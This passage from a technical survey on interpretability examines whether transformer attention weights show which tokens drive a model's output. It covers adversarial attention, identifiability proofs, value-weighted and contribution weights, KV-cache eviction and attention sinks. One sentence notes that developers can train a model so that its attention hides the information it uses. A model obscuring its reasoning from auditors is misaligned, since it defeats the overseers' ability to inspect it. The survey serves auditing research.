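| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning when the input is two texts, but not when it is one. Their evidence for the two-text case is weaker than it appears. In their sentence-pair models, one sentence influences the classifier only through the attention weights on the other. Making those weights equal removes the first sentence's influence completely, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. This shows that the weights carried information the model needed,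 but not that the words with the highest weights determined the answer.

Transformers also depend on attention more than recurrent classifiers do. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT, a transformer, its performance dropped substantially even on tasks that involve only one text. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that a model whose attention weights are all random and fixed does notably worse at language modelling than a normal transformer.

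Individual heads may still work without attention weights that respond to the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) selected the 10% of heads in the language model Qwen3-4B whose patterns varied least between texts, and replaced each head's pattern with a fixed average. Accuracy on five tasks fell by only 0.37 percentage points on average. These heads still pass on different value vectors for different texts, but their heatmaps mostly reflect token positions, so an auditor would learn little from the heatmaps about a particular text.

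In their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each classifier from different random starting values and measured how much attention varied between them. Attention was similar across copies on the film-review sentences, but it differed widely on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different adversarial weights for those summaries less surprising.

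Language models vary in the same way. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In deeper layers, the heads that varied most between copies also tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. An auditor who has worked out what a head does therefore needs to check again after the developer retrains the model.

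The third test used the word-by-word classifier in the table, which can't recover a word's information from neighbouring positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed fixed attention weights on it during training and testing. In all four tasks, it did best with weights from the normal LSTM, second best with weights it had learned itself, and worst with equal weights. Normal attention therefore tends to favour words that are informative even out of context, so it is not arbitrary. But the LSTM need not have relied on those words. It also reads the whole text before computing its weights, so the weights may reveal part of its prediction.

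For the fourth test, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. Each model used one set of parameters for all texts, so their own objection to hand-made weights does not apply. In all four tasks, they matched the original F1 scores with models whose attention diverged from the original by at least 0.4 on average. The models in the table diverge more, by 0.58 to 0.65, and only the diabetes score falls markedly. A model can therefore compute very different attention by itself and still give nearly the same answers.

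Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how easily different attention can give the same answer. For a similar change in output, it found attention weights that diverged much more from the originals than those of complete adversarial models did. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the adversarial model still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

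When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the adversarial models' weights to the word-by-word classifier, the classifier usually did badly. On both film-review tasks it did worse than with equal weights. They suggest that adversarial training deprives a model of some of its understanding of the data, but the adversarial LSTM classified film reviews as well as the original did, so it still had the information it needed. More likely, its hidden vectors carried information from informative words to the uninformative ones it attended to. If so, an auditor reading its heatmap would be wrong about which words mattered. In the anaemia task the adversarial weights worked as well as the normal ones, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the task's skewed labels and smaller changes in attention.

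### When a head's output fixes its weights

For transformers, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general result about when the output of a head determines its weights. Let a head read from n tokens through value vectors with d entries. Write a for the row of n attention weights and T for the matrix whose rows are the tokens' possible contributions, so that the head's output is aT. Adding a row of changes δ to the weights leaves the output exactly the same if

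δT = 0,

and the new weights are valid if the entries of δ sum to 0 and no entry of a + δ is negative.

Every contribution passes through a value vector with d entries, so T has rank at most d. The rows δ that satisfy δT = 0 and sum to 0 therefore form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. When n exceeds d + 1, infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output. The three-token example has n = 3 and d = 1, which leaves one dimension, the direction (1, −2, 1). With d = 64, a common size, this happens at 66 tokens or more, and at 1,000 tokens the space has at least 935 dimensions. In a model with a causal mask, n counts only the tokens up to the current position.

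The theorem guarantees that other weights give the same output, but they may differ only slightly from the original ones. In the three-token example, weights of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) can change to (0.5, 0, 0.5) without changing the output, because the middle value is the average of the outer two. With weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the first weight can move only between 0.97 and 0.985. When nearly all the weight is on one token, very different weights can give the same output only if some weighted average of the other tokens' values is close to that token's value.

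A head also can't produce every set of weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner's proof leaves out how the head computes its weights. Queries and keys with 64 entries produce a score matrix of rank 64 at most. Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each by the proof's method. All of them required scores of a higher rank, so the head could not have produced them. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, though still not unique in general.

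Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts grew towards 128 tokens.

In the three-token example, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for both sets of weights. It is correctly the same for both, since they are equivalent, but it no longer sums to 1, a problem that *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) addresses with a modified version. Effective attention also gives the third token 0.4 when the actual weights are (0, 1, 0) and the head uses nothing from that token. It depends only on the head's output and the tokens' contributions, so an auditor can't use it to find out which tokens the head used.

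### An explanation and the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They argue that people use attention as an explanation, not as the only explanation, and that a second heatmap that leads to the same answer does not make the first one false. For example, the earlier classifier marks a message as urgent if it contains "fire" or "smoke". If a message contains both, either word alone would have been enough, so "fire" is an explanation of the result but not the only one. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation in such a case, but they accept that others may find it reasonable to highlight one that is sufficient.

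How strong this objection is depends on what the explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't count against it, though someone then has to ask people whether they find it plausible. But Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that an explanation of that kind should be unique. They write that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output. Their own adversarial models show that this happens in some tasks.

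Requiring an explanation to be the only one possible would also rule out explanations that have nothing to do with attention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "one or the other but not both" and tested every part that might do the job alone. They found 85 parts that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Explanations tested by intervening on the network were not unique either. They suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. An auditor can reasonably apply this standard to attention too, but a heatmap would still have to meet it.

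### Auditing one fixed model

An auditor usually examines a single model with fixed parameters, which computes one set of attention weights for a given text. If a head gave the word "deadline" a weight of 0.8, that remains true even if many other weights would have led to the same answer or a retrained copy would attend differently. But the weight does not show that the model gave its answer because the head attended to "deadline".

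The auditor can test that claim by changing the head's attention weights, keeping its value vectors fixed, and running the rest of the model again. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that head attending to "deadline". The word may still have mattered, because its information can reach the answer through other heads and positions.

A changed answer is harder to interpret, because models perform worse with attention weights they were not trained with. The score of Vashishth's film-review classifier fell by 0.8 points when it was trained with equal weights, but by 6.3 points when the researchers imposed them after training. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap when they fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in a small language model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 0.7% when they did this in the middle of training and by 8.2% when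 they did it at the end. The auditor should therefore make equally large changes to other heads for comparison. If those change the answer just as often, the auditor can conclude little about "deadline" from the result.

All of this assumes that nobody has deliberately made the attention misleading. According to research that Brunner and colleagues cite, developers can train a model so that its attention hides what information the model uses, with very little loss of accuracy.

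## Why a high weight can move little information

An attention head can give a token a high weight and still take little information from it, even if nobody has tampered with the model's attention. If the token's value vector is close to zero, a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the head's output. Value vectors that point in opposite directions also partly cancel. A heatmap of attention weights leaves out the value vectors. Anyone who can read a model's attention weights can usually read its value vectors too, so researchers have used the value vectors to correct the weights.

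### Correcting for the length of the value vector

Write vⱼ for the value vector at position j after the head's last matrix has converted it to the length of the residual stream. What the head adds at the attending position is then

o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) scored each token by the length of its term in this sum, aⱼ‖vⱼ‖, instead of by aⱼ alone. This score is now called value-weighted attention.

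"Attention is Not Only a Weight" applied value-weighted attention to BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very high weights to separators, commas and full stops, but that changing the weights on separators does not affect the model's predictions. Value-weighted attention showed that these tokens generally contributed little, which explains why changing the separators' weights had no effect. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so the more a head attended to a separator, the shorter that separator's vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

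Among words in general, rarer ones tended to have longer value vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their value vectors, which an attention heatmap can't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a model that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention. A dedicated alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this is evidence of plausibility, because the model might not use the German word that a linguist would pair with the English one.

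Value vectors also differ greatly in length in newer models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the first token's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. But an auditor can't discount every token that attracts a lot of attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read both images and text. In Gemma-4, the image tokens with the most attention had value vectors of ordinary size and dominated the attention output of their layers.

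### Correcting for direction as well

Suppose two value vectors have the same length but opposite directions, and a head gives them equal weights. Value-weighted attention scores both tokens highly, although together they add nothing. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, avoid this by measuring how much each token adds in the direction of the output itself. Taking the dot product of both sides of o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ with o gives

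‖o‖² = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ · o).

Dividing by ‖o‖² turns the right-hand side into terms that sum to 1. Each term is the contribution weight of one token:

cⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ · o) / ‖o‖².

A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the contribution weight has three factors:

cⱼ = aⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vⱼ, o).

The cosine between the value vector and the output is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

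For example, a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2. Their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3), so the output is

0.8 × (0.1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 3) = (0.08, 0.6),

which has a length of about 0.605. The contribution weights are

c_A = 0.8 × (0.1 / 0.605) × 0.13 ≈ 0.02,

c_B = 0.2 × (3 / 0.605) × 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

| Share of each token | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 80% | 20% |
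| Value-weighted attention, scaled to sum to 100% | 12% | 88% |
| Contribution weight | 2% | 98% |

A contribution weight can also be negative. If A's attention weight drops to 0.6 and the remaining 0.2 goes to a token C with value vector (0, −1), the output becomes (0.06, 0.4), and the contribution weights are about 0.02 for A, 1.47 for B and −0.49 for C. They still sum to 1, but B's exceeds 1 because C cancels part of what B adds. Value-weighted attention would give C a positive score of 0.2, as if it supported the output. An auditor who sees a contribution weight above 1 should therefore look for tokens with negative weights, and should read contribution weights as percentages only if they are all positive.

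Cunningham and Cirone define a second version that compares each token with the combined output of all heads in the layer. These contribution weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions. A head with a small output therefore has small contribution weights at every position, even though its attention weights sum to 1 like those of any other head.

### Removing the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens

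Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contribution weights rank tokens better than attention does. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) on maths word problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. For every head, they averaged each token's score over all positions that could attend to it. Then they set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in each layer and measured the change in perplexity, the model's prediction error. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom ones should change it very little.

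The four measures compared nearly always ranked in the same order. Attention weights did worst. Value-weighted attention did better, and dividing it by the length of the layer's output helped slightly. The absolute value of the contribution weight did best. The main exception was DeepSeek-7B on web pages, where attention weights departed from this pattern when only a few of the top tokens were missing.

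The benefit also appeared on tasks with right and wrong answers. Cunningham and Cirone removed low-ranked tokens from LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). When they ranked tokens by contribution weights, they could remove more before accuracy fell.

The next table compares the measures in LLaMA-3.1-8B on web pages. Entropy is lower when a head's scores concentrate on fewer tokens. The last column shows how much of the variation in contribution weights each simpler measure explains, excluding the first token.

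| Measure | Place in the removal tests | Average share of the first token | Entropy over the other tokens | Variation in contribution weights explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 4th | 0.71 | 2.61 | 45% |
| Value-weighted attention | 3rd | 0.16 | 2.58 | – |
| Value-weighted attention divided by output length | 2nd | – | – | 58% |
| Contribution weight | 1st | 0.14 | 2.27 | 100% by definition |

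Attention multiplied by the cosine, with no correction for length, explains 83% of the variation, so direction makes more difference than length for ordinary tokens. The same holds for the first token, where this product explains 61% and value-weighted attention divided by output length explains only 16%. The first token's average shares in the table need some caution, because the paper prints identical values for its 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the first token's share is higher by contribution weight (0.24) than by value-weighted attention (0.15), although the text describes contribution weights as reducing it further.

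The removal tests also suit contribution weights. Setting a value vector to zero takes aⱼvⱼ out of the output, and the contribution weight is the part of aⱼvⱼ that lies along the output, so it would be surprising if it did worse than a measure that ignores this quantity. The result isn't guaranteed, because the removal also affects later layers, but Cunningham and Cirone compare contribution weights only with other measures based on attention. Their results show that the correction improves on attention weights, but leave open whether it is more faithful than gradient attribution. They also average scores over many positions and discard the sign, so they test which tokens matter to a text in general, while an auditor usually wants to explain one answer.

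### What changes when sinks are included

The main tests exclude attention sinks, which are positions that draw a large share of attention from many others, whatever their content. Cunningham and Cirone did not remove any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start-of-text token. They wanted to measure the importance of meaningful tokens, and removing sinks damages a model for other reasons.

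When Cunningham and Cirone allowed the removal of sinks, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights degraded the models much more gradually. They see this as a failure of attention weights, which rank sinks at the top. However, their test counts greater damage as evidence of a better ranking, and by that standard attention weights ranked the tokens better. The models evidently needed the sinks' value vectors, even if those vectors carried little of the text's meaning.

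A low contribution weight therefore does not prove that the model can do without a token. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures ranked some of the sinks low, and the model deteriorated early when those sinks were removed along with the other low-ranked tokens. According to the paper, sinks suppress unwanted content from other tokens.

### Deleting a token or only its value

The high weight on token A in the example also leaves less weight for B, because weights sum to 1. A's contribution weight of 0.02 does not include this effect. Setting A's value vector to zero changes the output by only 0.08, but deleting A raises B's weight from 0.2 to 1 and changes the output from (0.08, 0.6) to (0, 3).

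Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the general formula. If a head can no longer attend to token j and rescales its other weights to sum to 1, its output changes by

Δⱼ = aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) × (o − vⱼ).

The effect depends on both the attention weight and the distance between the value vector and the output. In the example, the change has a length of about 2.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so by this test A matters four times as much as B, which is also the ratio of their attention weights. The two ratios always match when there are only two tokens. With more tokens, differences in distance can make a token with a lower weight matter more than one with a higher weight.

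An auditor who wants to know what content a head passed on should look at contributions, and A's was almost zero. To find out what the head would have produced without A in the text, the auditor should use the deletion formula or rerun the model. Rerunning it also captures any changes that deleting A causes in the vectors at later positions.

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all previous tokens, and software can delete some of them when memory runs short. The model's accuracy afterwards shows how good the selection was. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks, for texts of 128,000 tokens.

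| Model | All tokens kept | Best 5% by attention (SnapKV) | Best 5% by the deletion formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |

Selecting tokens by attention alone kept most of the score with a twentieth of the tokens, so attention is a fairly useful guide to importance. Adding the value vectors recovered between about half and two thirds of the lost score, but the benefit depends on how a method uses them. CriticalKV, which limits a looser estimate of the change in output, scored 78.7 on Llama, slightly below attention alone.

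Ignoring value vectors did more harm in a test on maths problems. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-4B keep only about a quarter of its stored tokens while it worked on GSM8K. The model answered 88.4% of the problems correctly with all tokens and 64.3% when it kept only tokens chosen by attention. Reserving half of the places for tokens with large value vectors raised accuracy to 80.5%. When Chang and colleagues deleted the tokens with the largest value vectors, accuracy fell to 14.3%, compared with 53.2% when they deleted tokens at random. The model often repeated itself without reaching an answer.

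These experiments delete weights and values together. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated them by activation patching. They gave models instructions, such as rules for vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that either agreed with the instructions or partly violated them, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. The violating text made invalid answers more likely. The researchers then ran the model on the prompt with the violating text and replaced the information attention moved from the prompt to a position near the start of the answer with the information it moved there when the text agreed.

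Replacing both the attention weights and the value vectors shifted the model back towards valid answers. In four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, replacing only the value vectors produced 65 to 83% of that shift, and replacing only the attention weights produced 8.5 to 15%. An auditor who compared attention heatmaps for the two versions of the input would have been studying the smaller part of the cause. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the two versions contained different retrieved texts, so their value vectors were bound to differ. The weights might well account for more if the text stayed the same and only the question changed.

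### From one layer's output to the answer

A contribution weight describes a token's share of one attention layer's output, which the model processes further before it produces an answer. The residual stream already holds a vector for the position, and that vector may be much larger than the attention output. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends value-weighted attention to include this vector. It compares what a position keeps of its own vector with what it receives from other positions, in 32 versions of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa.

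Later layers may also use only part of the output. In the two-token example, A contributes 2% but supplies the entire first entry of (0.08, 0.6). If a later layer uses only that entry, A determines everything the layer receives from this head.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore measure contributions towards the answer instead of towards the layer's output. A language model computes a score for each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector u for that token. They score a head's contribution from position j as

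aⱼ (vⱼ · u),

where u belongs to the correct answer. They illustrate this with a text from which the model must infer that the answer is "Yuki" by reading about the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 and adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

They used this measure to find heads that retrieve information from a long text, then disabled the top 50 in Qwen3-8B. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to zero. When they chose the heads by attention alone and kept the rest of the method the same, the overlap fell to 0.148. The two methods performed about equally well on two of the six models, and attention alone did better on Gemma-3-27B. Disabling that model's top 20 heads by attention reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by contribution to the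 answer. Including the value vectors made the selection more reliable, but did not improve it on every model.

This measure treats a head's output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by activation patching, which includes the response of later layers, only two of the top ten matched this measure's top ten. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one first-layer head in a four-layer language model. They found that six of the eight heads in the third layer together erased about 91% of it by writing vectors in the opposite direction. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, most of the erasure stopped.

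For the text "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head appeared to contribute to the correct continuation, "bottom". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated texts, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it did not depend on the cupboard text. They studied a single head in a small model, so their result does not show how common such erasure is in large ones. They recommend checking contributions by activation patching and testing prompts that have different correct answers.

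## Why attention collects on tokens that carry little information

In most language models, heads give more attention to the first token of a text than to any other, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a count in which the first token often had the highest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. In many models this token is only a marker for the start of the text. On a heatmap with one row per attending position, this attention sink appears as a vertical stripe. An auditor who assumed that high attention means high influence would conclude that the model bases its answers on the marker.

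### What a head does when it has nothing to add

Many heads do something useful only in certain contexts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Everywhere else the head has nothing to add, but its weights must still sum to 1, so it has to attend to some token.

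When an attention head has nothing to add, it can put nearly all its attention on one token whose value vector is close to zero. The apostrophe head attends by default to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector in the text, while the apostrophe has the longest. If the head instead spread its attention evenly over a text of 1,000 tokens, each would get 0.001, and the head would add the average of all the value vectors, which is rarely zero. If the value vectors of all ordinary tokens were near zero, the head would have nothing to pass on after an apostrophe.

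The sink's score must be much higher than the other scores for it to get most of the attention. If 999 tokens have a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 5, the sink gets only exp(5) / (exp(5) + 999) ≈ 0.13 of the attention. With a score of 10, it gets 0.96.

### How researchers discovered sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to let chatbots run indefinitely. To save memory, they tried deleting the oldest stored keys and values. When they ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and stored only the latest 1,024, its perplexity rose to 5,158. When they stored the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, perplexity was 5.40.

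The first four tokens of a book can hardly contain the information a model needs to predict a word hundreds of pages later. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this by replacing those tokens with line breaks, which gave a perplexity of 5.60. The model's predictions depended on having some tokens in those positions, but barely on which tokens they were.

The model broke down because deleting a token passes its share of attention to the others. In the example with a sink score of 10, removing the sink raises an ordinary token's weight from 1/23,025 to 1/999, a factor of about 23, so a head that had added almost nothing now adds a mixture of everything in the text.

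Llama-2-7B needed several such tokens. Its perplexity was 11.88 with one initial token, 9.59 with four and hardly lower with eight. Xiao and colleagues suspected this was because the training texts did not all begin with the same token. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on texts that all began with one token, whose vector the model could learn, and it needed only that token. Other researchers had described the same pattern years earlier. Barbero and colleagues mention the names "null attention" and "no-op" (a programming term for an instruction that does nothing).

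### Why the first position attracts attention

According to Xiao and colleagues, the first token becomes the sink because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it, while positions before a middle token cannot attend to that token.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one even on random tokens. But when the text was one token repeated 64 times, the figure fell to 0%. The causal mask limits the first token to attending to itself, while each later token also takes in a mixture of the tokens before it. In the repeated text, that mixture consists of identical vectors, so every position ends up with the same vector as the first, and attention spreads over all of them.

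*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) provides evidence that the mask contributes to sinks. Small attention networks with a causal mask developed sinks on the first token even though they had no information about position. When the mask treated the first few tokens as a common prefix, sinks formed on all of them. Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues made the first two tokens of every training text random, the sink appeared mainly on the second. An auditor who removes only the first column of every heatmap may therefore miss sinks elsewhere.

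The score of a token depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle between them. In LLaMA3-8B, the keys of the first token are unusually short, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries. For the same query, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.9 scores higher than a key of length 10 at a cosine of 0.1, because 2 × 0.9 is more than 10 × 0.1. So the first token scores highly with almost every query, whatever the query represents.

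*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how this happens in the smallest GPT-2. Each query is the sum of a part computed from the text and a fixed learned vector, the query bias. The key at position 1 points along that bias, so every later position gives it a high score. The researchers measured the average attention on position 1 in 300 texts, before and after interventions.

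| Intervention in GPT-2 | Average attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase which word stands there | 0.561 |
| Give it the position vector of the second token | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias in all layers | 0.251 |

The sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the word. But sinks also develop in many models that have no query bias, and in others that have no position vectors of this kind. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must produce sinks in different ways, so a method that removes them from one model may fail on another.

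The causal mask also limits what a sink on the first token can contain. A start marker that attends only to itself has the same vectors whatever text follows, so a weight of 0.8 on it cannot mean that the head read something about the contract there. The head can only vary how much of one fixed vector it adds. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, changed this by letting the marker attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, without retraining. The average accuracy of four models that read images and text rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The sink weakened, and attention shifted towards the content of the prompt. Evidently, later positions can take in information from the marker when it contains any.

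### Sinks as biases

If the first token serves only as a bias, a model should stop using it once it has a separate bias. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with about 60 million parameters. In some, they gave each attention head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a fixed value vector. In others, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to 1.

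| Model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the added key | Prediction error (validation loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Added key with a value of zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Added key with a fixed value of length 20 | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid weights, not scaled | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid weights, scaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

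An added key with a value of zero completely replaced the first token as the attention sink, and the model predicted text as well as before. In this model, the sinks contributed no content. When the added key had a long value vector instead, attending to it was no longer harmless, and the first token became the sink again.

The sigmoid models show that requiring attention weights to sum to 1 is at least part of the cause. Without that requirement, a head can give every token a weight near zero, and sinks practically disappeared. They came back when the sigmoid weights were scaled to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, unscaled sigmoid weights reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

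### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Attention's averaging, repeated over many layers, tends to make the vectors at different positions alike, until the differences between tokens become hard to recover. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that sinks limit it, which would explain what a network gains from having so many idle heads.

They derive an upper limit on how strongly a small change at token i can affect the vector at token j after L layers:

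sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (product of the attention weights along a path from i to j),

where C is a constant of the network and the sum runs over all paths that information can take through the layers. The weight at each step is summed over heads, and a path may also stay at the same position, because the residual stream keeps each position's own vector. Suppose every head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink. The other tokens then share 0.1, and within one head per layer, paths that move between them twice have a total weight of at most 0.01 instead of 1.

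Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing single words in texts given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. This fits their account, but removing a marker the model normally sees may also disrupt the model for other reasons. The formula is only an upper limit, and its derivation ignores that changing a token also changes the attention weights.

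If this account is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both patterns, in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves, and found that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. Gu and colleagues had compared five model families and found a clear increase with size in only one, Pythia. Percentages from different papers are hard to compare, because fewer heads count as having a sink when texts are longer or the threshold is stricter.

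The over-mixing and idle-head explanations are compatible, because a head that does nothing at most positions also mixes no information there. The over-mixing explanation adds a reason why deep networks might benefit from many such heads.

### When a softmax model needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax transformers need sinks to solve one type of task, so a better training method could not avoid them there. The task resembles the work of the apostrophe head. Each sequence begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is the trigger. The model must output the mean of all tokens from the second one up to the trigger itself when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

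For a model with a single attention layer, the theorem takes any ε and δ above zero, however small. It then guarantees an error level η such that every softmax model whose worst error is at most η satisfies

weight on the start token ≥ 1 − ε

at all positions except the trigger, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the possible inputs. In plain terms, a model that solves the task almost perfectly must put almost all its attention on the start token whenever it has nothing to output.

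The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a head often gives ordinary tokens a substantial share of its attention at positions where it must output zero. The value vectors of those tokens must then be close to zero, because Ran-Milo shows, by reducing the problem to short sequences, that larger ones cannot regularly cancel each other. But a token's value vector is the same for every position that attends to it, so at the trigger the head would receive almost nothing from the tokens whose mean it has to output, and it would fail.

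The theorems hold only under narrow conditions. The sequence length is fixed, the content of the tokens is random with a bounded probability density, and only the start token is always the same. The theorems cover attention layers without the feed-forward parts of a real transformer. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one non-trigger position. Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers of four heads each that solved the task, and one of its heads gave the start token almost no attention.

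Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that solves the task without error and without a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. This result matches that of the sigmoid experiment and suggests that penalising attention to the first token is a poor way to get a readable heatmap, because a softmax model that must do nothing at some positions may develop a sink elsewhere.

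### One stripe, two computations

The explanations so far cover only sinks that absorb attention a head doesn't need. A head may also give one position most of its attention because that position holds something every other position needs. Both cases produce the same vertical stripe in a heatmap. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell them apart.

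In an idle sink, the value vector is near zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. Let s be the sink and suppose that it receives at least 1 − ε of a head's attention, while the head's output is no longer than δ. The output is a weighted sum, so

aₛvₛ = o − Σⱼ≠ₛ aⱼvⱼ.

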